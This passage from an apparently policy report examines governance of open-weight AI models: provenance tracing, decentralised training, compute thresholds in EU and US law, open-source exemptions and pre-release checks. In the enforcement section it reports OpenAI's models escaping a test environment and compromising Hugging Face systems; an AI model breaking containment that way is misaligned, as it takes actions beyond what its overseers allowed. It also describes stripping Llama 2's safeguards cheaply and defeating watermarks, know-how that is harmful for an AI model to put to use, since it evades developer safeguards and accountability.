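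Model cards can also help identify a model's parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested two methods on 2,055 derivative models whose parents were already on record. With the parent field removed, a simple program that picked out model names from the card found the right parent in 54.3% of cases. A statistical method that used only the known links between models ranked the right parent first in about 44%. Because the two made different mistakes, combining them raised the average score from about 0.55 for either alone to 0.83, where 1 would mean that the right parent always came first. However, the test included only models with a recorded parent, and an uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can delete the parent's name from the card and the configuration file in a minute.

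#### Comparing the weights

Hiding the resemblance between two models' weights takes more effort. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so the fine-tuned model remains measurably similar to the original. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently, and methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone. Testing one suspected pair takes little computation.

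Searching a whole site is much harder. With 2.75 million models there are nearly 3.8 trillion possible pairs, and comparing a pair directly means reading every byte of both files. Lan and colleagues instead computed a compact fingerprint for each block of weights and compared the fingerprints. They built the system to save storage space, and it cut the space needed for a sample of 2,890 models by 70.5%, so the fingerprints were evidently good at finding similar weights.

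A close match between two models does not prove that one was derived from the other, though. When the researchers took four blocks at random from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, the best match for each came from a different model. A model can resemble another that shares its ancestor more closely than it resembles the model it was derived from. An investigator could use a match to narrow the search, but would need dates, account records or an admission to establish who copied whom.

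False matches are another danger. If a test wrongly links one in every thousand unrelated pairs, comparing one suspect model with 2.9 million others would produce about 2,900 false matches. The test would be far more useful for checking a short list of candidates than for searching millions of models.

Casper and colleagues identify several situations in which current methods of tracing a model's origin fail or work poorly. Most methods assume that a model has one parent, so merged models are a problem, and nobody has a good way to measure how much each parent contributed. Distillation trains a new model on another model's answers, so there are no inherited weights to compare, though a newer method that examines only a model's outputs may help. Most available methods are also not robust enough to trace a model whose developer has disguised its origin.

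#### Watermarks

A developer can make a model easier to trace by putting a watermark in it. Some watermarks nudge the model's choice of words as it writes, creating a pattern that a detector can recognise, but anyone running the weights can switch that step off. More durable watermarks are built into the weights, either as a faint numerical pattern or as an unusual response to a particular input.

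Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning, merging and compression can each make current watermarks for identifying a model's output undetectable. The model in the example went through all three, though no one was trying to remove a watermark. Some watermarks in a model's weights are fairly hard to remove, but distillation or a combination of changes can still defeat them. Researchers have no standard test of how well watermarks survive realistic sequences of changes, so a high detection rate in one experiment is a poor guide to how well a watermark would work in general use.

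Developers may rarely use provenance methods such as watermarks. Casper and colleagues read the technical documents for 16 prominent open-weight models and found no mention of such methods. Some developers may use watermarks without saying so, which would make the marks harder to find and remove.

#### Registries

A registry would record each model's maker, parent and exact files. It could identify each file by a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The same file always produces the same code, so hashes are reliable for finding exact copies. But changing one byte produces a different code, so every fine-tune, merge or compressed version would need a new entry.

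AI bills of materials list what went into a model. The ones that Erfan and colleagues studied mostly repeat what the uploader disclosed, so they are only as reliable as the uploader. Newer tools create a signed record during training, with hashes of the data and software. This makes the record harder to forge later, but a signature from a pseudonymous account does not identify the account's owner. Cryptographic proof that a developer trained a model in a particular way would be stronger evidence, but Casper and colleagues say it currently requires too much computation for large models.

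Registration would probably work best for companies, big intermediaries and others with a reputation to protect. A hobbyist who removes safeguards on purpose has little reason to register unless a host refuses to accept unregistered models. Even then, the host would need to compare model weights to catch false declarations about a model's origin.

### Decentralised training

Tracing tools are built on the assumption that the first model in the chain has an identifiable developer. With decentralised training, hundreds of people may contribute computing power to that model, and some projects let them join without giving a name.

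Models are usually trained in data centres, where thousands of chips constantly exchange updates over very fast connections. The public internet is too slow for this, so decentralised projects reduce how much data the machines send. In one approach, each participant trains a full copy of the model separately for a while on a share of the data, then sends a compressed summary of the changes. The software combines the summaries, and everyone continues from the result. In another approach, each machine holds only a few layers of the model and passes its intermediate results to the next machine. In both, the software has to cope with machines that leave without warning or send bad data.

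This has worked on a small scale for some years. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a volunteer run that finished in 22 days on consumer hardware, when a standard server with eight data-centre chips would have needed over three months. More recent runs are much larger. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six arithmetic operations (FLOP) for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training data. That gives these rough totals:

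| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, organised by Prime Intellect (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Covenant-72B, from the Templar project (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP |

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes its training run as the largest collaborative one up to that point and reports results competitive with those of centrally trained models of similar scale. But outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 40 times that of Covenant-72B, and leading companies have scaled up considerably since. Covenant-72B is also well below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which European rules presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

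Cost may limit further growth. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, finds the early results most promising for models of a few billion parameters. It also notes that projects do not usually report their total costs, so it is hard to tell whether training over the internet is cheaper than renting a data centre. Covenant-72B shows that much larger models are possible, but it does not show whether they are economical.

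#### Whether anyone is in charge

*Agora* (2026), the technical report on Pluralis-8B, says that "No single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster". That fairly describes who owned the machines. Over 40 days, 330 contributor nodes took part, most using consumer graphics cards, and nobody needed permission to join.

The organisers decided to train a model of 8.6 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. They also wrote the protocol that every machine had to follow and ran a small set of operator nodes alongside the contributors. Unlike someone who lent a graphics card for a week, they could have chosen different data or tested the model before publishing it. By the tests of knowledge and control, they are the original developer, much as a company would be.

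Covenant-72B also let participants come and go freely, and paid them for useful work. Software called Gauntlet scored contributions and rewarded honest ones, so whoever set its rules had a good deal of influence over the training. Many participants were probably businesses or investors, because each supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which cost far more than most people could spend on a hobby. Prime Intellect is a company, as is Nous Research, which coordinates training through a blockchain. All these projects have organisers whom a regulator could question, even if it could not identify every contributor.

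A training run could, in principle, have no organiser who can be held to account. Someone could take published training software, start a run under a pseudonym, offer payment in cryptocurrency and disappear while the run continued to completion. *Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes a design that would complicate matters further, in which participants train and run a model together without any of them obtaining its full weights. Such a model would presumably stop working if enough participants withdrew, but no single participant could hand it over for testing.

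For now, an anonymous developer has little reason to organise a decentralised training run. Finding contributors attracts attention, while one person can fine-tune a smaller open-weight model on a rented machine. A developer whom enforcers cannot identify is therefore much more likely to have modified an existing model than to have trained one in a decentralised run.

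## Deciding which duties fall on whom

Identifying the hobbyist who removed a model's medical warnings achieves little if the hobbyist had no duty to keep them. Lawmakers have tried dividing duties by size, so that the biggest developers owe the most, and by openness, so that people who publish their work owe less. They have also tried dividing duties by control, so that people have only the duties they are able to carry out. Most laws mix these approaches.

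### Duties by size

A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance from the planned number of parameters and tokens, but nobody can measure how dangerous the model is until it exists. Because compute costs money, a high compute threshold also exempts anyone without a large budget. Several American laws and bills add a test of revenue or spending.

| Law or bill | Training compute | Revenue or spending |
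|---|---|---|
| California, S.B. 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Basic duties at any revenue, full duties above $500 million a year |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Full duties above $500 million a year |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Basic duties at any revenue, with two heavier tiers for companies that earn and spend more |
| EU AI Act | About 10²³ FLOP for a general-purpose model; above 10²⁵, a presumption of systemic risk | No test |

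In California, anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold has to publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's legislature first passed a bill that covered developers based on how much they spent on computing power, then adopted California's figures.

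The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that even the draft's basic duties applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A well-funded company with less revenue could therefore have trained a frontier model without having any duties under the draft. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this gap the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars without selling a product.

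The sponsors closed this gap in the bill they introduced in July. Anyone who crosses the compute threshold would have to meet the basic duties from that day. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, puts the next tier at more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The top tier, where those figures rise to $5 billion and $10 billion, would contain roughly five companies, which would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

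The American compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP excludes all the decentralised training runs described earlier. The largest, Covenant-72B, used less than one two-hundredth of that amount. It counts as a general-purpose model under the European Commission's guidelines, but INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B fall below the compute threshold in those guidelines.

Some very capable models fall below the higher thresholds too. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, was one of the strongest open-weight models of its time. It had a trillion parameters but used only 32 billion of them to process each token. The usual estimate of training compute counts only these active parameters. By that method, training K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the European threshold for systemic risk and about a thirtieth of the American one.

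The Commission can handle such a case because it can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. CSIS concludes that the European rules cover more models and harms than any American state law. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the compute and money thresholds by rule, according to a summary from Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Raising them would help if ordinary companies started to cross them, but not if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

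Thresholds also determine which kinds of actor have duties. CSIS notes that S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on developers, whereas S.B. 1047, the vetoed California bill, would also have covered auditors and suppliers of computing power. California's threshold counts only the computing power that a developer uses or plans to use itself. Someone who fine-tunes another company's frontier model on a rented machine therefore isn't a frontier developer, however capable the resulting model is.

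The case for size thresholds is mostly practical. Developers can know before they start whether the law applies to them, and a regulator can check this from purchase records or data-centre bills. Scott Franklin, a Florida congressman who supports the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement from Obernolte's office that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". A volunteer project could hardly afford the audits that the bill requires of those companies, and most volunteer models are much less capable than the companies' models. But a modifier can start with a capable model that someone else paid to train, so the modifier's own spending is a poor measure of what the modified model can do.

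### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", roughly the person or organisation that develops a model and puts it on the market. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who changes a model usually becomes a provider too if the change took more than one third of the compute used to train the original.

The estimate from the previous section shows how much training that allows:

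Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Take a model slightly smaller than Kimi K2, with 30 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

- **Original training:** 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- **One third of that:** 9 × 10²³ FLOP
- **Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens:** 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The fine-tuning uses one fifty-thousandth of the limit, though a hundred million tokens is about 75 million words and not a particularly small job. To become a provider, the modifier would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens. The number of active parameters is the same in the original training and the fine-tuning, so it cancels out, and the limit for ordinary fine-tuning is a third of the original number of training tokens.

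Removing a model's safeguards can take far fewer than 100 million tokens. The governance research group Convergence Analysis (2024) quotes Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, who worked on an experiment that did this to Meta's Llama 2 with a few hundred examples. Retraining the largest version cost about $200, and the model stayed helpful but would also do harmful things. Llama 2 is an old model, and developers have since worked on safeguards that are harder to remove, but the compute rule would still treat the same modification the same way.

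If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines set a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The fine-tuning in the example would use about 1/1,800 of even the lower threshold.

In the earlier health app example, none of the people who changed the model would become a provider under this test. The first hobbyist's fine-tuning was far too small. Merging two models and compressing the result involve little or no training, so no amount of either would normally count. The company that trained the base model keeps its duties, but only for the model it released.

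When the Commission published the guidelines, it knew that few modifiers would meet the test, which it intended mainly for larger modifications in future. It had reason to be lenient, since there are millions of derivative models and most fine-tuning is for harmless purposes such as adding a new language or writing style. A modifier who meets the test only has to document the modification, and doesn't take on responsibility for everything in the original model.

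Still, compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. A company could use a third of the original compute to teach a model Finnish and become a provider, while someone who removed its refusals for $200 would not. A better test would be whether the model's behaviour had changed, for example by comparing its answers to the same safety questions before and after. American officials may get a chance to try this. If Congress passes it, the FRONTIER Act would give them 180 days to define a "substantial" modification, and nothing in Trahan's summary ties the definition to compute. However, the definition would probably matter only for developers already above the bill's threshold.

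### Lighter duties for open-source models

The AI Act also exempts open-source developers from some duties, mainly to avoid discouraging research and innovation. To qualify, a developer must release a general-purpose model under a licence that lets people use, study, change and share it. The developer must also publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use.

A developer who qualifies does not have to:

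- write technical documentation for regulators
- supply documentation to firms that build products on the model
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere

It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A separate exemption covers complete AI systems, such as an open-source chatbot, unless they are high-risk, do something the Act prohibits or come under its rules on telling people about AI-generated content. So the firm behind the health app could not rely on the openness of the base model if its own app counted as high-risk.

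Many "open" models do not qualify for the exemption. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that allow only research, or that require separate permission above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 has a user limit of this kind. Nobel and colleagues argue that the division into open and closed came from open-source software and fits AI badly. But an exemption requires officials to decide which models count as open source, and it gives companies a reason to describe their releases that way.

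Charging money can also end the exemption. Developers lose it if they sell access to the model or require users to pay for essential support. They don't necessarily lose it by offering an optional paid service alongside a free download, which matters a lot to companies such as Moonshot that publish weights and also sell hosted access. The rule is meant to stop businesses from avoiding duties on a commercial product by also publishing it, but it is hard to apply when the free release is itself a way of finding customers.

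An open-source provider loses the whole exemption if its model is classed as posing systemic risk, either because training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP or because the Commission designated a smaller model. The provider then has the same duties as a closed one and must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The exemption therefore mostly helps developers of models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes Covenant-72B and, judged only by compute, Kimi K2.

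The documents that these developers can skip would be useful to others. A small firm choosing a model for a health app would want a clear account of the model's limits, but Laufer and colleagues found that about a third of models on Hugging Face had no model card. The argument for the exemption is that users can inspect an open model themselves. That is a good argument for models like Olmo, whose data and code are public, but a small firm can't work out from the weights alone what its model learned about drug combinations.

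An American bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would exempt only fully open-source models from its disclosure rules, according to LegisLetter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). That exemption would fit its purpose better, depending on how officials defined "fully". It would also help very few developers, since none of the sixteen notable releases in Mozilla's survey included the data recipe.

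#### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so many of the models people download today are not yet fully subject to the rules.

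*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. OpenAI had plenty of reasons to do so, as a famous company with a legal department and an existing relationship with the regulator. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies only to models with systemic risk, so a small open-source project in a similar position might not have to report to the office.

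### The open-source steward

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act provides a different kind of lighter treatment. It requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to design them securely, fix vulnerabilities and provide updates, but it largely leaves out free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. But many companies build their products on such software, and a foundation often looks after it. The Act calls such a foundation an open-source software steward.

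A steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Lawmakers had in mind bodies like the Apache Software Foundation, which supports much of the software behind websites. Stewards have to adopt a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as far as they are involved in developing the software. Unlike manufacturers, they don't have to certify each product.

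Authorities cannot fine a steward for breaking these rules, although they can fine manufacturers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue. They can still tell a steward to correct a problem. In Bovens's terms, a steward has to answer questions and may face a public finding against it. Exempting stewards from fines seems sensible for foundations that rely on donations, since a large fine might close the only group able to fix the software. The exemption would be less suitable for a foundation that a rich company set up to look after its own code.

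The steward category could be useful for AI. A foundation that maintained a popular open-weight model could publish a policy for reported faults, keep a contact address and warn the firms that used the model. However, only organisations can be stewards, which excludes loose groups of volunteers with no legal form and individuals who upload fine-tuned models under a pseudonym. The reporting duties only began in September 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how stewards behave without the threat of a fine, and many maintainers may not know that the rules exist.

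### Two Californian laws that lawmakers rewrote

Dividing duties by control means assigning them according to what each person can do. California's legislature had to consider this twice in 2026, after open-source developers objected to laws written with companies in mind.

#### Age checks in operating systems

The dispute over California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), a law that is not about AI, was about who could carry out a duty. The act became law in 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. It requires operating system providers to ask for the user's age or birth date when someone sets up an account. The system then shares with apps which of four age groups the user is in.

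Apple and Microsoft can do this fairly easily because they control the account setup and can change it with an update. But *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) points out that nonprofits, small teams or volunteers maintain many versions of the open-source operating system Linux, and that some of these have no central user accounts. The law also seemed to make people responsible even if they had only contributed code to an operating system or an app. Penalties for negligence were up to $2,500 per affected child, so a volunteer project with a thousand child users in California could have faced $2.5 million in penalties.

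Buffy Wicks, the Assembly member who wrote the law, introduced an amending bill, AB 1856, in February 2026. She did so after hearing from Linux developers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, according to CyberInsider (2026). It became law on 10 September. The final text, which CalMatters (2026) publishes, made three changes that matter here:

- The duty applies only if an operating system has an account-setup feature.
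- "Application" no longer includes software components that nobody offers to consumers as separate apps.
- "Operating system provider" no longer includes anyone who distributes the system under a licence that lets people "copy, redistribute, and modify" it.

Slater treats the amendment as a good example of matching duties to control, but only the first two changes fit that description. A project without account setup has no natural place to ask users their age, and the author of a small component does not decide how the finished product treats children. The third change depends on the licence instead. CyberInsider expects it to exempt Ubuntu and Fedora as well as volunteer projects, although one company, Canonical, produces Ubuntu and another, Red Hat, sponsors Fedora. Canonical could probably add an age question to its installer without much trouble, but it would be exempt because its software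 is open.

The licence test could also exempt companies that should be covered. EFF welcomed the exemption but said it was unclear how it would apply when a company puts an open-source operating system into a commercial product. A company that sells laptops with its own version of Linux controls the setup screen as much as Apple does. If the exemption covers that company, children using its laptops lose the protection even though the company could provide it.

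#### Labels on AI-generated images

Lawmakers rewrote California's AI Transparency Act in the same session. The act requires providers of AI systems that generate images, video or audio to embed a hidden label in the output, giving the provider's name, the system and the time. The original version covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. A provider that licensed its system to another firm had to require the firm, by contract, to keep the labelling. If the provider learned that the firm had removed it, the provider had to revoke the licence.

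In June 2026, GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, a maker of image models, in objecting to the revocation rule. Open-source licences are normally permanent, so that people who build on the software know nobody can take it away. A developer who has given everyone a permanent licence cannot withdraw it from one firm. The group also argued that revocation was unnecessary, because the law already covered people who modified and deployed AI systems.

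The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, accused the companies of deliberately misreading open-source licences to oppose a law they disliked. It noted that none of them had released a complete generative AI system under an open-source licence. It also pointed to clauses in the GPL, a widely used open-source licence, that require anyone who cannot obey both the licence and another legal duty to stop distributing the software.

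The state can directly forbid a firm to distribute an unlabelled image generator, whatever the licence says, so open-source licensing did not make the law unworkable. But a rule that makes the original developer cancel the firm's licence assumes that the developer kept the right to cancel, and many open-source developers gave up that right when they published.

The final amendment, S.B. 1000, became law on 30 September. *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the new process. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it breaks the law, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send the licensee a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and must report back. If the licensee fails to do so, the provider reports the licensee to the attorney general. The provider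 has no duty to monitor or investigate licensees.

This is much closer to a duty based on knowledge and control than the licence exemption in AB 1856 is. A developer who cannot revoke a licence can still send an email, and nobody has to trace anonymous downloads. But a developer that pays no attention to what its licensees do will rarely learn of a problem, so it could avoid the duty for years even when a quick search would have shown one.

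S.B. 1000 also removed the million-user threshold, so anyone who produces an image, video or audio system that the public can use in California now has the labelling duties. The old law had applied to perhaps a dozen companies, all with staff to handle compliance. While the bill was still pending, *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now* warned that the duties would extend to someone who posts a modified version of the image model Stable Diffusion, with penalties of $5,000 per violation per day.

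Those small providers may not be able to do what the law requires. The hidden label has to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but a person with the weights can often switch off the labelling in an afternoon. The duty applies only as far as it is technically feasible. A court might decide that this limit excuses most open-weight models, or that a developer who cannot make the label last should not publish. A company can pay a lawyer to advise on that uncertainty, while a hobbyist will probably ignore it or stop publishing.

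### Should everyone have the same duties?

Slater concludes from the Californian debates that duties should depend on what people know and control, and that laws should not broadly require developers to monitor what others do with their work. He would not exempt open-source developers. But because many harms depend on how someone uses a model, he would put more of the duties on companies that have the necessary systems and contact with users.

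Dries Buytaert, who founded Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, proposes a similar division in *Responsibility follows control*. Model developers would be responsible for testing models and deciding whether to release them. Hosts would check where files came from and that nobody had tampered with them. Firms that build products would control what the AI can access and when a person must approve its actions. Users would be responsible for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers pass a test, and a bar may be liable for serving someone who is already drunk.

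Drupal itself works this way. The project is not responsible if someone uses it to build a fraudulent website. But its security team does control how reported flaws are handled, so it keeps each flaw private until a fix is ready, then tells site owners to upgrade.

*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) argues that open-source developers should have the same duties as closed companies. Atkinson is a former in-house lawyer at Ai2, the institute that produces Olmo and one of his main examples. He argues that open-source developers often do the same potentially unlawful things as closed companies, such as training on copyrighted work without permission, but expect more lenient treatment because they share the results. He sees no reason to think that open models benefit society more than closed ones, and so no reason to give them privileges.

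He would make one exception, a safe harbour for scientific research that meets four conditions. The institution must be a nonprofit, and the main purpose of the activity must be scientific research, not product development. Its releases must be for non-commercial use only, under licences that require people to share modified versions on the same terms. Only verified researchers at nonprofit institutions may have access. These conditions would exclude almost everything that people now call open source, because open-source licences allow commercial use and let anyone download the files. To qualify, Ai2 would have to make its releases much less open.

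David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley who used to work at Meta, also opposed exemptions in an article for Tech Policy Press. He prefers to call open models "unsecured" because users can remove their safeguards. Slater replies that openness is not a measure of safety. Open developers can test and document their models too, and a closed model can cause harm if a company deploys it carelessly. This is a fair objection to the term "unsecured", but it does not address the fact that safeguards are easier to remove from a downloaded model.

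Despite their disagreement, Slater and Atkinson could probably agree on most duties that arise before a model is published. A developer has complete control over its training data, so a rule based on control would hold open-source and closed developers equally responsible for using stolen books. It would also hold both responsible for testing a model before release and reporting the results honestly.

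A rule based on control and a rule of equal duties would lead to different results after a model is released. Suppose a model has memorised someone's private medical details, and that person asks the developer to remove them. A closed company can retrain the model or add a filter for every user. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but copies of the old one remain. Under a rule based on control, the open-weight developer has done its duty once it has corrected its own version and warned users. Under equal duties, it is still in breach and could have avoided this only by not publishing the model. Atkinson lists the impossibility of deleting data among the privacy problems of generative AI and thinks open distribution makes the risks worse.

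Equal duties of this kind could amount to a ban on open weights, even if lawmakers never voted for one. If every developer had to be able to withdraw a model within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, Moonshot could not legally publish Kimi's weights. Some people would welcome such a ban for the most dangerous models, but it is better for lawmakers to decide that openly, through rules about release, than to impose it as a side effect of a rule about recalls.

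A serious problem with basing duties on control is that developers can give control away. A company that keeps its model on its own servers has to watch for misuse, but if it publishes the weights, it can say that it no longer has any control. If publishing reduces a company's duties, some companies will publish for that reason. *On the Proposed California SB 1047* expresses a similar worry as a principle of tort law, that people are responsible for harm they could reasonably have foreseen, with no exception for open source.

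Buytaert's division addresses much of this by treating release as a decision the developer controls. A company that knows it will not be able to fix a model after release should test it more beforehand, so its duties come earlier instead of disappearing. This only works if lawmakers impose those earlier duties. The AI Act does so for models with systemic risk, but below that level it does nearly the opposite, giving open-source developers fewer duties before release even though they also have less control afterwards.

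Control is also harder to prove than size. An enforcer can check whether a company spent $1 billion on AI, but lawyers could argue for months about whether a volunteer group had "meaningful control" over a merged model. Size thresholds are therefore a good way to decide who must pay for expensive measures such as outside audits, but a bad way to decide whether someone who modifies a model should disclose the changes, because disclosure costs almost nothing.

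In the health app example, most of the useful duties would be small, such as passing on the earlier warnings or mentioning their removal. Only the firm that built the app would need to spend much on checking medical answers, and it was also the one earning money from them.

Even small duties can be too much for a person working alone if they involve running a service or understanding a statute. S.B. 1000 partly solves this problem. It requires providers to offer the public a free tool for checking whether an image came from their system, but lets them use a qualifying tool that someone else runs. A host could offer standard safety tests in the same way, so that a hobbyist would only have to start the tests and publish the result.

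## Deciding whether a model's weights may be published

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, one organisation that a regulator can find controls the model. The developer can run more tests, fix a fault, delay the launch or offer the model only as a hosted service. After publication, neither the developer nor a government can take the weights back. If the most useful duties on open-weight developers come before release, someone has to decide whether release goes ahead, and for most models the developer decides alone.

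A check on publication is little use if other people already have the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved, and about a week later someone posted a link to them on 4chan, an anonymous forum. In decentralised training runs where each participant trains a full copy of the model, strangers hold the weights before training is finished. A check on such a run would have to come before training started, or at intermediate stages.

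People who modify models also publish them, and a modified version can be more dangerous than the original. But no authority could examine the thousands of models that people upload every day, so serious proposals for a government check concern the original developers of very large models.

### Four kinds of check

Under voluntary testing, a developer lets officials or outside experts test the model before release but may ignore their findings. Mandatory evaluation makes the tests compulsory, though a bad result does not necessarily stop the release. Licensing forbids release until an official approves it. Under a system of emergency orders, developers may release a model unless an official orders otherwise.

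Which of these a government chooses matters less for a hosted model, because the company can withdraw the model later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. With open weights, an official who acts a day late has missed the only chance to keep the model private. Licensing avoids that problem, but it makes every developer wait, including those with harmless models, and a slow office could delay a release for months without ever refusing it.

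Developers can also release a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and looked for misuse meanwhile. A developer today could offer hosted access first and publish the weights a few months later. If someone found a serious fault in the meantime, the developer could still act on it before publishing the weights.

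The United States began with voluntary testing. An executive order signed around the start of June set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In August a White House framework exempted American open models. The exemption fits the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encouraged American companies to publish open models so that other countries would build on them.

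The exemption seems backwards as a safety rule, because officials review the models that a company can withdraw and leave out the ones it cannot. Its best defence is that American open-weight models are not at the frontier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest of them in early December, was about six months behind the closed models, so reviewers would probably have seen similar abilities already. But that argument supports an exemption based on lower capability rather than openness. An exemption for openness would be much harder to defend if an American company published the weights of its best model.

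The system has also become less voluntary. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### The bills before Congress

Three bills would establish a check in law. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Jay Obernolte formally joining her. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have released a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff has announced the MONITOR Act (Targeted News Service, 3 December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike the July version of FRONTIER, none would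 override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent verification organisations | An order from the government; no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Failure to meet federal standards, or a decision by the Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | The lack of a licence, which every advanced model would need |

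Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and it would make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause third parties. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, said developers should show "they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately.

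#### Whether publishing weights counts as release

The July text of FRONTIER, which Trahan's office published, defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. That plainly includes a public download, so a company could not argue that it only posted a file and that other people deployed the model. The text also lists releasing model weights as an example of a "substantial modification". A company that ran a model as a hosted service for six months and then published the weights would therefore have to reassess the catastrophic risk, even if the weights had not changed.

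SAFE AI would require tests before internal or external deployment, and MONITOR would require a licence before release. In ordinary English, publishing weights is both deployment and release. It would still be safer to say so in the statute, as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) does by expressly counting the release of an open-source system as deployment.

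Under the July version of FRONTIER, though, the Commerce Secretary could learn of a dangerous model too late to prevent its release. Developers must publish a transparency report "before or when" they deploy a model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, so a developer could post the report and the weights at the same time. The largest companies would be less able to surprise the Secretary, because their outside assessors would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk. A well-funded start-up below the top tier would have no such assessor, and such a company might publish its best weights to attract customers.

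A fairly simple remedy would be to require developers to notify the Commerce Department a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, before they publish a frontier model's weights. Companies already plan large releases further ahead than that.

#### What an order could do before and after publication

Under the emergency power in the July text, the Secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The text defines this as a risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation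 per day.

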